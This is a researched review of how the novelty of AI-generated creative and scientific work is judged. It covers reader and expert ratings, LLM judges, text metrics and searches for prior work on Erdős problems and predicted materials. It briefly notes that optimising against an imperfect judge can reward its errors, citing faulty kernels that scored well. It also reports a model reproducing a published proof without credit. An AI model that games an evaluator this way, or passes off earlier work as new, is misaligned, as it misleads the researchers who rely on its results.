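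Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges mostly cited clarity and flow as reasons for their judgments, while experts cited narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. Experts also marked down passages that a detection program flagged as typical of AI, while lay judges hardly did. The program flagged 97% of the AI's passages before the AI was fine-tuned and 3% afterwards.

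Trained readers agreed with one another far more often than general readers did. In the first round, agreement about writing quality was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the trained readers had common standards, which they may have learned on similar courses, but not that those standards were right, since there is no fact about quality to check them against. The three models are now old, so the trained readers' preference for human writing in the first round may not hold for current ones.

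Winning this contest required imitating an existing author well, so it is better evidence of skill than of originality. For *Dual-pathway processing of AI-generated Chinese ink painting*, Qin, Chai and Zhong (2026) showed AI and human ink paintings to 120 people, half of them professional artists, without saying which were which. Artists and non-artists gave the AI paintings similar scores for expressiveness, but the artists gave them lower scores for cultural authenticity. Ink painters value the trace of a particular painter's hand and brush, and a viewer has to know the tradition well to notice when it is missing.

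Judgements can also depend on who people think made the work. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), readers who were told nothing about ten poems rated the AI ones 5.30 out of 7 and the human ones 4.18. They also took more of the AI poems to be human. Ratings were 0.81 points higher when readers were told that named poets, rather than an AI program, had written the poems. For short fiction, *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference between stories labelled as human and those labelled as AI, although the human label scored slightly higher and the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Where labels do affect ratings, a low rating for a work known to be by AI may be weak evidence about the work itself.

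### Recombination by machines and by people

Critics of AI art often argue that it only recombines what people have already made. *Seeding Diversity into AI Art* (2022) gives a technical version of this argument, which is that image generators learn the patterns in their training pictures and so tend to produce typical images. The fall in average novelty on the art site and the many rivers of time both support this as a description of what the tools do by default.

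One reply is that human artists recombine existing work too. Picasso combined Western and African art, and few people think less of him for it. As with the mathematical proofs, calling a work a recombination doesn't settle whether it is original. Critics would have to show that AI combinations are more predictable or less interesting than human ones.

Another reply is that the artist is the person using the tool. *The Prompt Artists* (2023) cites Aaron Hertzmann's view that the people who apply image models create art, while the models themselves don't. The artists interviewed there cared a lot about originality, and some ran image searches to check that nobody had already made their picture. *The Creativity of Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) also finds creativity in how people choose which images to keep and which belong together in a portfolio. Supporters often compare the technology to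 photography, which they say changed what artists did without replacing them.

The follow-up study of the art site gives this view some support. The range of AI users' ideas began to grow faster after the October 2022 release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model that people could retrain on their own images and control in much more detail. It had not grown noticeably when Midjourney came out. New ideas also came from more people. Among AI users, the share of corner works made by the top tenth of contributors fell from nearly 35% before these tools existed to about 23% by the end of 2023, while among other artists it stayed above 30%. Users were also gaining experience, so better control may not be the whole reason. Because AI users found fewer new ideas per picture, the study supports the claim that people can use AI to explore more, but not that each attempt becomes more inventive.

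The measure usually won't count a work that blends two existing ideas as new, because the blend falls between them, inside the boundary. Zhou and colleagues admit that their method could miss a synthesis like Picasso's. Uzzi's citation metric for scientific papers, by contrast, gives high scores to unusual combinations. AI could therefore look more original in science than in art simply because researchers used different formulas.

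There is much less evidence on whether AI has helped people create new styles. The fall in peak visual novelty counts against the idea, but those figures cover only the first months after each artist adopted the tools. The follow-up deliberately left out visual style. Measuring how much a picture differs from earlier ones is also an incomplete test, because an unusual picture starts a style only if other artists imitate it. Researchers would have to follow unusual AI-assisted works for years to see whether other artists, including those who don't use AI, imitated them.

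## How experts and language models rate AI ideas for novelty

Experts can rate a scientific idea before anyone tests it, much as readers rated the stories and poems. Ratings cost far less than experiments, and researchers can survey people in several fields using the same questions. But a rating records only how new an idea seems to one person, who may not know that someone published it years ago.

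### Authors judge ideas for their own papers

The largest survey of this kind is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It began with 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, of which 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in the social sciences and 3% in chemistry. An LLM extracted each preprint's research question, background and hypotheses. Then 26 LLMs from eight providers proposed their own hypotheses from only the question and the background. A filter removed cases where the question or background was worded too similarly to the authors' hypotheses.

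Participating authors each received five AI-generated hypotheses for their own paper, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. They rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and from 1 to 7 for how likely they were to pursue it. They first had to pass a short test. In one question, they had to choose the more novel of two explanations for city pupils' poor science results, given background that already mentioned class size. The correct answer was that crowded surroundings train the brain to respond fast instead of reasoning slowly. This explanation may well be false, but the survey measured novelty separately from truth.

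Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them gave 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The response rate was low, but respondents were similar to non-respondents in age, output, citations and past work involving AI.

A paper's authors are among the people best placed to judge a follow-up to it. But those surveyed knew that AI had written the hypotheses, and nobody rated human hypotheses alongside them. The survey's ratings can therefore be used to compare fields, but not to tell whether AI ideas are more or less novel than people's.

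### Small gaps between fields

Social scientists gave the AI ideas the lowest average ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. The differences between fields were small, and every field's averages were around the middle of the scale.

Bao and colleagues think disagreement within the social sciences is a more likely cause than the other explanations they considered. Social scientists often have several competing theories for the same behaviour, so a hypothesis that is sensible under one theory may look wrong to a supporter of another. There is less support for the explanation that LLMs saw less social science in training, because short phrases from the social-science questions were more common in a large sample of training text than phrases from biology or chemistry. The scores also count against the explanation that people already understand so much about human behaviour that an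 LLM trained on their writing produces only obvious ideas. Obvious ideas should score well for probability, but the social-science ideas scored worst.

That is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and social scientists may just be stricter raters. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that a 5 in one field means the same as a 5 in another.

Scientists' willingness to pursue the ideas also differed by field, mainly because of senior researchers. On the seven-point scale, medical scientists were 0.04 points more willing than social scientists among the least-cited third of respondents, and 0.37 points more willing among the most-cited third. Senior scientists were less inclined than junior scientists to use the ideas, though they rated them about as novel.

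None of this tests the impression that AI is more inventive in biology than in software or art. Bao and colleagues left out the preprint site with most of the papers in computing and mathematics, because LLMs have trained on so much of it and those papers seldom test hypotheses. There is no equivalent survey for art. The models in Bao's survey date from 2025 or earlier, and each gave a single answer, without the rounds of criticism that Co-Scientist uses.

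### Few predictions of no effect

AI hypotheses nearly always predicted an effect. In a sample of 10,000 papers, the authors predicted no effect or difference in about 1% of cases. The highest rate for any model was 0.33%, and several models were at 0.02% or below. When the authors predicted no effect, at least one LLM also did so for the same question only 9.4% of the time.

One example question was how the political mix of people's social-media feeds affects their feelings about the opposing party over six months. The authors predicted no change, because party loyalties are too stable for a few months of different posts to shift them. GPT-4o predicted that more posts from the other side would reduce hostility. Another model, o3, predicted that these posts would reduce hostility among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones.

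A prediction of no effect can be very novel when everyone expects an effect, so an AI system that avoids such predictions misses a class of possible discoveries. Bao and colleagues suspect that this avoidance comes from the training text, since scientists seldom publish results that show no effect. Their instructions to the models may also have contributed, because they asked for "publishable" hypotheses and a prediction of no effect is harder to publish. The scientists who predicted no effect may also have had early results pointing that way, which the models had no access to.

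### Novel ideas seem less likely to be true

The more an AI hypothesis resembled the author's own, the more probable and less novel the author rated it. Each 0.1 increase in cosine similarity between the two hypotheses was associated with a rating about 0.34 points higher for probability and about 0.32 points lower for novelty.

Part of this trade-off comes from the definitions. The survey described a probable hypothesis as intuitive and a highly novel one as following "an unconventional reasoning path", so few ideas could score 9 for both. But the trade-off is also real, because an idea that fits what an expert already believes will seem both likely and familiar.

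When novelty and probability conflicted, scientists mostly chose probability. An extra point of probability raised their willingness to pursue an idea by 0.31 points, compared with 0.12 for an extra point of novelty. They would therefore be about 0.19 points less willing to pursue an idea that was one point more novel and one point less probable. The effect of probability was larger in biology and medicine (about 0.33 points) than in the social sciences (0.27). Bao and colleagues attribute this difference to the cost of failed experiments in the life sciences.

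This preference could make AI-assisted science look more conventional than the AI's suggestions were. The newer "reasoning" models in the survey, which work through a problem before answering, produced hypotheses about as varied as the human authors' own. If scientists pick the safest of these, the published papers will cover a narrower range.

### What changed when people carried out the ideas

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared AI and human ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with language. Forty-nine of them wrote proposals, an LLM-based system wrote others on the same topics, and 79 researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing which were AI-written. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84.

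In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out proposals assigned at random. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on a proposal and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's advantage disappeared, as Kanke (2026) notes in *RTASTE*, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

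It makes sense that effectiveness scores changed, since reviewers could now see whether an idea worked. The fall in novelty scores is more surprising, because running an experiment doesn't change what people knew before it. Perhaps the first reviewers mistook unfamiliar wording for an unfamiliar idea, and the finished paper showed that the method was ordinary. Or perhaps the second reviewers marked novelty down because the results were disappointing.

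Reviewers tend to give high novelty scores to papers they like for other reasons. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, examined papers submitted to a leading AI conference whose reviewers had agreed that the work was either very novel or hardly novel. A paper's group correctly predicted whether the conference had accepted it in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97% for empirical novelty. Good papers may be more novel, so this doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong, but it does mean that their novelty scores can't be separated from their view of the whole paper.

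A high novelty rating on an AI-generated proposal is probably a poor predictor of how new the finished work will seem. The 2024 result also came from only one field, and the human participants wrote their ideas for the study, so these were not necessarily their best.

### When an LLM is the judge

Asking experts is slow, so many developers use an LLM judge instead. They give it the background, the idea and a description of the scale, and it outputs a score. AI research systems often use these scores to decide which of their own ideas to pursue.

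Bao and colleagues gave three LLM judges the same instructions as the human raters. The correlation between the LLMs' scores and the experts' never exceeded 0.35 on any measure, which means an LLM's scores accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the experts' scores. The best judge was a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that could search the web.

Scores from all three LLMs clustered in the upper middle of the scale, whereas human raters often used the extremes. Telling the LLMs to give a 1 or a 9 when an idea deserved it barely widened the spread. An LLM that gives nearly every idea a 6 or a 7 is of little use for picking the best one from a long list.

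LLM judges also gave AI ideas higher novelty scores than human ideas. Across 5,000 questions from the preprints, DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' hypotheses 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Differences in feasibility and probability were negligible. The preference for AI ideas may be justified, since the human reviewers in the 2024 study also rated AI proposals as more novel. But the authors' hypotheses were at a disadvantage, because the LLM judges scored novelty against a background taken from the authors' introductions. An introduction usually leads up to the paper's hypothesis, which can make the hypothesis look expected.

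Judges that compare an idea with earlier papers may do better. Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, 2025) built a system that agreed with reviewers' conclusions about novelty 75.3% of the time, while human reviewers agreed with one another 62.8% of the time. But the system used GPT-4.1, and the same model also combined the reviewers' scattered comments into a single assessment and decided whether the system's conclusions matched it.

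### Research questions that experts found narrow

LLM judges and experts can reach opposite verdicts on the same material. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) uses research questions instead of full proposals, because a question can be judged without asking whether a method will work. Its test set, RQ-Bench, has 1,434 questions reconstructed from 746 computer science papers. For each question, models read the earlier papers that had inspired it and wrote five questions of their own. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the models' questions and the original authors' question for originality, non-obviousness, and how well they addressed a gap in earlier work.

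The result depended on how the questions were presented. The best of GPT-5.5's five questions beat the authors' question for non-obviousness 44.5% of the time when Gemini scored each question separately, and 79.3% of the time when it judged them all together.

Neither figure shows that the AI questions were better, because the best of five questions has a large advantage over one other question. If all six were equally good and the scores were random, with no ties, one of the AI's five would rank first five times in six, or 83% of the time.

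Sinhahajari and colleagues then gave two experts 50 pairs of questions, each containing the authors' question and GPT-5.5's best. The experts compared the two for non-obviousness without knowing the source of either.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
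| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

The two experts gave the same verdict on 60% of pairs and the two LLMs on 52%. Agreement between an expert and an LLM ranged from 22% to 40%. The LLMs preferred GPT-5.5's questions partly because LLM scores had determined which of its five questions counted as the best. That can't explain why the experts preferred the authors' questions.

The experts said that many AI questions were framed as gaps in the literature but were narrow, often a small adjustment to one of the background papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini to rate how closely each question was tied to its sources, its ratings were consistent with the experts' view. On a scale from 0 to 3, where lower means broader, the authors' questions averaged 0.47 and GPT-5.5's averaged 1.35. So an LLM judge can detect this narrowness when asked about it specifically, but its general novelty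 ratings don't reflect it.

These experts preferred the human work, while those in the 2024 study found the AI work more novel. But the two studies used very different human work. RQ-Bench takes its human questions from published papers that were among the most cited in their subfields, and the experts may have recognised some of them. The human proposals in the 2024 study were not selected this way. AI ideas may compare well with an ordinary researcher's proposal but poorly with the question behind a successful paper.

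### Metrics that compare texts

Other novelty metrics skip judgement altogether and compare an idea's text with earlier text. Like the citation-based metrics, they are cheap to run on thousands of items. A simple one counts overlapping word sequences. If A is the set of two-word sequences in the idea and B is the set in the earlier text, then

novelty = 1 − (sequences in both A and B) / (sequences in A or B)

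Suppose the earlier text is "gut bacteria shorten lifespan". The claim "gut bacteria extend lifespan" shares one of its five word sequences with that text, so its novelty is 0.8. The claim "intestinal microbes reduce longevity" shares none, so its novelty is 1. A paraphrase of the earlier claim therefore scores higher for novelty than a claim that contradicts it.

Embeddings reduce this problem because a paraphrase has nearly the same embedding as the original. Novelty is then the cosine distance between the idea and its background, or between a paper and the closest earlier paper. Another metric, perplexity, measures how hard the idea's words are for a language model to predict from the background:

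perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

where n is the number of word fragments in the idea and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to each. If every fragment had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. A surprising idea should score high, but so will nonsense.

Bao and colleagues tested these and several other metrics on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently for novelty. All the metrics were close to chance at picking the hypothesis that the scientist had rated more novel. Perplexity scores from four language models correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.94, but had little or no correlation with the experts' ratings. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that their scores measure novelty.

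In RQ-Bench, the AI questions were slightly farther from the background papers than the authors' questions were, according to two embedding models. A distance metric would therefore have ranked the AI questions as more novel, although the experts found them narrower.

Since expert ratings have faults of their own, Liu and Zhai test metrics without using any. They change the set of earlier papers and check whether the score for a paper moves in the right direction. Their three rules, which they call axioms, are:

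- A paper's novelty should fall when the earlier papers contain more of what it says.
- It should rise when the earlier papers are less relevant to it. A paper on translation should look more novel beside a library of medical imaging papers than beside other work on translation.
- It should fall when the comparison moves to later papers, because the field has had more time to reach the same ideas.

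A metric must follow all three to measure novelty properly, though one that does may still be bad. Liu and Zhai applied the tests to ten systems, using papers on AI research, and none did well on every test.

Two of the embedding metrics almost always gave a lower score after the researchers added an exact copy or a paraphrase of the paper to the comparison set. When the researchers instead spread a quarter of the paper's claims over several other papers, one metric's score fell only 66% of the time and the other's only 53%. This is a serious fault for judging AI ideas, which may combine claims from many sources.

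RAG-Novelty, a system in which an LLM reads a paper along with summaries of similar ones, failed even to detect an exact copy. Yet it was easily the best at matching conference reviewers' scores for technical novelty, with a correlation of 0.69. When Liu and Zhai replaced the summaries with those for another paper chosen at random, the correlation barely changed, to 0.68. The LLM was evidently predicting from the title and abstract whether reviewers would like the paper. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero.

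### New experiments that anyone would think of

An experiment may be new only because nobody has had time to do it. Kanke gave six recent models seven papers on language processing, published in August or September 2026, and asked for small follow-up experiments. Another AI system ran them, and other models judged the results. Of 415 proposals, 194 were sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of.

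To identify the obvious proposals, Kanke had each model list ten follow-ups after reading only the paper. These lists included matches for 44% of all the proposals. Most of the matching proposals still counted as new because the papers were so recent. In patent terms, they would qualify as novel but probably be rejected as obvious.

The models differed greatly. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each had 42 of their 70 proposals judged to be non-obvious and to go beyond the paper, compared with seven of 70 for Claude Fable 5.1. Results from one model, or from the older ones in Bao and colleagues' survey, may therefore be a poor guide to how another performs.

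These counts depend on LLM judges, because no people took part in the judging. Two of the judges searched the literature, and Kanke counted a proposal as new only if neither found close earlier work. The measures of obviousness didn't fully agree, since a fifth of the proposals judged non-obvious and beyond the paper also appeared on a list of obvious follow-ups. Rankings of the proposals agreed more between models from the same company than between models from different companies, so using several judges from one company is a weak check.

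### Training a judge on experts' choices

Bao and colleagues also tried to build a better judge from their survey. They paired ideas that the same scientist had rated differently, so it didn't matter how strict or lenient each scientist was. They then trained an open model, Qwen3-14B, to give each idea a score. As with the Elo ratings in Co-Scientist's tournament, the gap between two ideas' scores gives the chance that a scientist prefers one to the other. Training adjusts the scores so that the idea the scientist preferred scores higher, with a wider gap when the scientist rated the two ideas further apart.

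The test used pairs of ideas kept out of training, and random guessing would get half of them right. The LLM judges' figures come from asking them directly which idea was more novel.

| Judge | Agreement with scientists about which idea is more novel |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 61% |
| Trained model, all fields | 62–63% |
| Trained model, social science only | 64% |
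| Trained model, biology only | 69% |

The general model did slightly better than the best LLM judge. However, the LLM judges' answers often changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two ideas or reworded the question, a problem avoided by scoring each idea separately. Training on one field helped most in biology, which had the most data. In chemistry, which had the least, the specialised model did worse than the general one.

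Bao and colleagues point out that their model also does better than peer reviewers, who agree 61% of the time on which of two papers is better. That comparison is loose, because the reviewers judged finished papers submitted to conferences, mostly in computing. The trained model also had the scientist's own hypotheses. Scientists tended to rate ideas like their own as less novel, so the model could get some pairs right just by checking for a resemblance to those hypotheses.

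A judge like this could help a scientist sort a long list of AI suggestions. Using it inside a system like AlphaEvolve would be riskier. The judge gets about a third of pairs wrong, so after many rounds the top scores could go to ideas that benefit from its errors. Sakana's faulty kernels got top scores in a similar way.

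## Finding out whether a result was already known

Finding an earlier paper that contains an idea proves that the idea is old, however novel the judges thought it was.

### How to search for earlier work

In an invented example, an AI agent reports that it can predict from their sound which cooling fans in a data centre are about to fail, and that replacing those fans early cuts electricity use by 4%. The agent is making at least three claims: failing fans make a distinctive noise, a certain program can recognise it, and early replacement saves 4%. A searcher should list these claims separately, because they may appear in different papers.

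The next step is to list the names other people might have used for the same idea. A search for "fan noise" will probably miss the best matches, because mechanical engineers write about acoustic condition monitoring, factory managers about predictive maintenance, and wind-power researchers about bearing faults. The searcher tries each name, then looks through the references of the most relevant papers and the later papers that cite them.

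The searcher then compares the closest papers with each claim. Suppose an old paper describes a program that detects worn bearings in factory pumps by their sound. It covers most of the first claim, and perhaps the second if the two programs work the same way, but not the 4% saving. The agent has found a new use for an old method, which a single verdict of "novel" or "not novel" would not show.

Finally, the searcher asks specialists, who may know of a student thesis, an abandoned project or a remark in a paper on another topic. Unpublished knowledge also matters in the dispute over the enzyme that Anthropic announced in September 2026.

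Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, measured how much a program misses if it relies on keywords. They gave it 58 ideas already in the literature. With keyword search alone, it recognised 5% of them as known. Their full system, which recognised 90%, also searched with the whole text of the idea, kept the 100 papers with the most similar embeddings, and had an LLM rank these by whether they shared the idea's purpose, method, evaluation and application.

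The test included no new ideas, so a program that called everything old would have scored 100%. The reason for the improvement is also unclear. A version that ranked papers by general relevance recognised only 14% of the ideas as old, although about eight of its top ten papers were also in the full system's top ten.

### Ten "unsolved" problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. He deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, called it "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved them. "Open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, as The Decoder explains.

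*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, gave the model a link to or screenshot of each open problem and told it to search the internet for a solution. Besides the ten solutions, it found significant partial progress on ten other problems.

Some of these papers would have been very hard to find with an ordinary search. Problem 515 concerns a broad class of functions f, and asks whether there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ. A paper from 1984 answers a more general question about integrals of e^(−F), where F is any "subharmonic" function, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. The two questions are connected because

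|f|^(−λ) = e^(−λ log |f|)

and λ log |f| is subharmonic, so the general theorem covers Erdős's question. But the paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem, and a search for the integral as he wrote it would not find it. The solution to problem 1043 was in a brief comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an older paper in German, which GPT-5 translated.

Finding these papers was useful, even though the announcement was wrong, because better search saves mathematicians from working on problems that have already been solved. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on another listed problem before discovering that someone had solved it in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

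Failed searches are useful too. Bloom, Terence Tao and others began to post them on the site as what Bubeck and colleagues call a "soft certificate" that a problem is still open. How much a failed search tells us depends on how good the search is. Suppose 20% of the problems on a list already have a published solution, and a search finds such a solution 90% of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance that a solution exists falls from 20% to

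(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

If the search finds only half of the existing solutions, the chance is still 11%.

### What AI has solved since

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that Aletheia kept 212 answers after its own checks. Mathematicians reached a firm verdict on 200 of these and found 63 technically correct, but 50 of the 63 answered a misread or misstated question. The other 13 solved the intended problem, though nine of those problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had found five of the nine solutions there and worked out the other four itself.

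That left four solutions that seemed to be new. At one stage the team had counted nine, but the number fell as they searched the literature, consulted outside experts and heard from readers. Looking for earlier solutions took them longer than checking the mathematics. One problem had already been answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed not to know that Erdős had asked the question. Another was almost the same as a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

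Feng and colleagues say that mathematicians seldom duplicate earlier work in this way. They suspect it happened so often here because the solutions were too simple for anyone to have drawn attention to them. They did not consider any of the four new solutions substantial enough for a research paper.

Two amateurs had a similar experience, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto announced that he and Liam Price had used an LLM to solve problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January they had a solution to problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. But Barreto, who is also one of Feng's co-authors, says the solution closely follows earlier human arguments, so it was still not very original.

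On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so it is very unlikely that a forgotten paper had already refuted it. The model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a leading journal without hesitation. In August, OpenAI announced ten more results from its Astra model, including solutions to three other Erdős problems.

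A July 2026 tally in *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists about 60 cases in which AI worked with little human help and nobody has found comparable earlier work. In about 25 other cases, people found such work only afterwards. By this count, roughly three in ten of the results that at first seemed new were not entirely new. The share could rise as people keep searching.

### New to a database

Materials scientists have had a similar dispute over what counts as new. A-Lab is an automated laboratory in which robots mix and heat powders to make compounds that calculations predict to be stable. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

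Other chemists then re-examined the X-ray measurements A-Lab used to identify its products. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) summarise the dispute in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. The calculations assume an ordered crystal, in which each element has its own positions in a repeating pattern. In a real sample, two elements may share the same positions at random. Leeman and colleagues argued that this disordered form is a different material from the predicted one. They concluded that none of the 41 was new, that about two-thirds were probably known disordered compounds, and that most of the rest were also in the literature.

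In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues say they meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data. After checking the other 40 by hand, they confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive. The paper, now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports that A-Lab made 36 of its 57 targets, counting partly disordered versions as successes. This is decent evidence that robots can make predicted materials, but it doesn't show that any of the 36 were new compounds.

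Critics have also questioned the predictions themselves. GNoME, from Google DeepMind, greatly enlarged the set of crystals predicted to be stable. Cheetham and Seshadri reviewed its candidates and found little evidence that these were at once new, credible and useful, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates structures with requested properties, proposed TaCr₂O₆. Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that chemists had made a disordered form of it in 1971.

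Such mistakes happen partly because databases are unreliable about what people have already made. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) describes attempts to make 16 predicted compounds, nine of which produced the target or another crystal form of it. Three of these products were nearly identical to known structures that were effectively in the training data. Three more resembled known structures that the Materials Project, a large public database, had wrongly labelled as theoretical.

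Di Gianluca and colleagues knew about all these cases but still missed some earlier reports. They tried to make 34 predicted compounds and relied mainly on the databases to exclude known ones. A more thorough search afterwards found papers that described three of the compounds they had made. Three others (GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si) formed a predicted ordered structure and had no earlier report. A fourth, YCoSi₃, had a new structure, but a 1974 study had already listed its composition.

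### Old methods under new names

AI-generated research proposals can also describe old methods in new terms, making them harder to recognize. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copied methods in 50 AI-written documents on language processing and related topics. Thirty-six were proposals newly generated by the system that Si, Yang and Hashimoto built for their 2024 comparison of AI and human ideas. The rest were published examples, four from that study and ten from Sakana's AI Scientist.

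The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three papers. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed with it. Twelve documents, or 24%, kept a score of 4 or 5. The share was 36% when it included cases in which the authors could not be reached.

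One of the copied proposals was an example from the 2024 study, in which reviewers had rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones. It proposed building a "resonance graph" to measure a language model's uncertainty. An existing paper had described the same method but called the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix", and that paper's authors confirmed the match. The reviewers had scored proposals for novelty without searching for sources, so they could easily have missed the earlier paper.

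The new study probably found copying that the earlier one missed, but it may have exaggerated how much there was. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to assume that the AI had copied, and in four cases the researchers who had supposedly been copied lowered an expert's score by two points or more. Nobody searched human proposals in the same way, so the 24% figure is not evidence that AI copies more than people do. The proposals also came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model.

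An LLM can also reproduce a published proof without citing its source. Bubeck and colleagues describe two computer scientists who had wondered for years about a question in coding theory. GPT-5 gave them a proof of half the answer, and they worked out the other half. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the full answer almost three years earlier, with the same proof that GPT-5 had given. When they asked GPT-5 Pro about the question in a new session, it named Alon's paper. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". Asking for earlier sources in a separate session is a simple precaution, but a failure to find any is only weak evidence that the result is new.

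### How automated checks go wrong

Most systems that generate research ideas also search for earlier versions of them. In the system Gupta and Pruthi used, an LLM writes search queries for a database of papers and collects up to 100 results. It then picks the ten closest and compares the proposal with each. If any is substantially the same, the system discards the proposal.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested whether seven such checks failed to spot old ideas or wrongly rejected new ones. For the first error, they had an LLM rewrite 95 recent AI papers as proposals, each disguised in four ways. They ran the test with the original paper in the small library that the check could consult, then again without it. For the second, they used 400 AI-generated ideas that matched nothing in the library but included something researchers later published.

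| Check | Disguised papers rejected | Rejected with the original removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 100% | 94% | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 100% | 24% | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 95% | 31% | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 22% | 0% | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0.0% |
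| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

The filter from Si and colleagues caught every disguised paper, but it also rejected 94% of the same proposals when the original could no longer be found, so its perfect score in the first column is little evidence that it can recognize known results. ScholarEval made the opposite error and accepted everything, although Liu and colleagues had to choose its pass mark themselves, as they did for ResearchAgent and version 2 of the AI Scientist.

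The filter's results also depend heavily on the model and the library. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, the filter from Si and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a live search and removed only about 1% of proposals. Here it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a fixed library of closely related papers.

ClaimNov is Liu and colleagues' own check, and it works much like the manual search described above. An LLM splits a proposal into one to four claims, finds the most similar claims in earlier papers, and grades how fully each one covers the new claim. The grades run from 0 to 1, and ClaimNov combines them with the best match first:

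coverage = (e₁ + ½e₂ + ¼e₃ + …) / (1 + ½ + ¼ + …)

If the three closest matches score 1, 0.5 and 0, the coverage is 1.25 / 1.75, or about 0.71. But if one paper contains the whole claim and nine others are unrelated, the coverage is only about 0.5, even though that one paper is enough to show the claim isn't new. ClaimNov therefore passes the individual matches to a stronger LLM, which makes the final decision.

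That LLM doesn't reject a proposal just because one of its claims is old. When Liu and colleagues tried a stricter rule that rejected any idea with a known central claim, the share of ideas rejected among those that were later published rose from 1.5% to 56.8%. Good research usually includes some old claims. In another test, they added one known contribution to each of 100 new ideas. ClaimNov accepted 91 of the modified ideas but correctly named the source of the known contribution in only 25.

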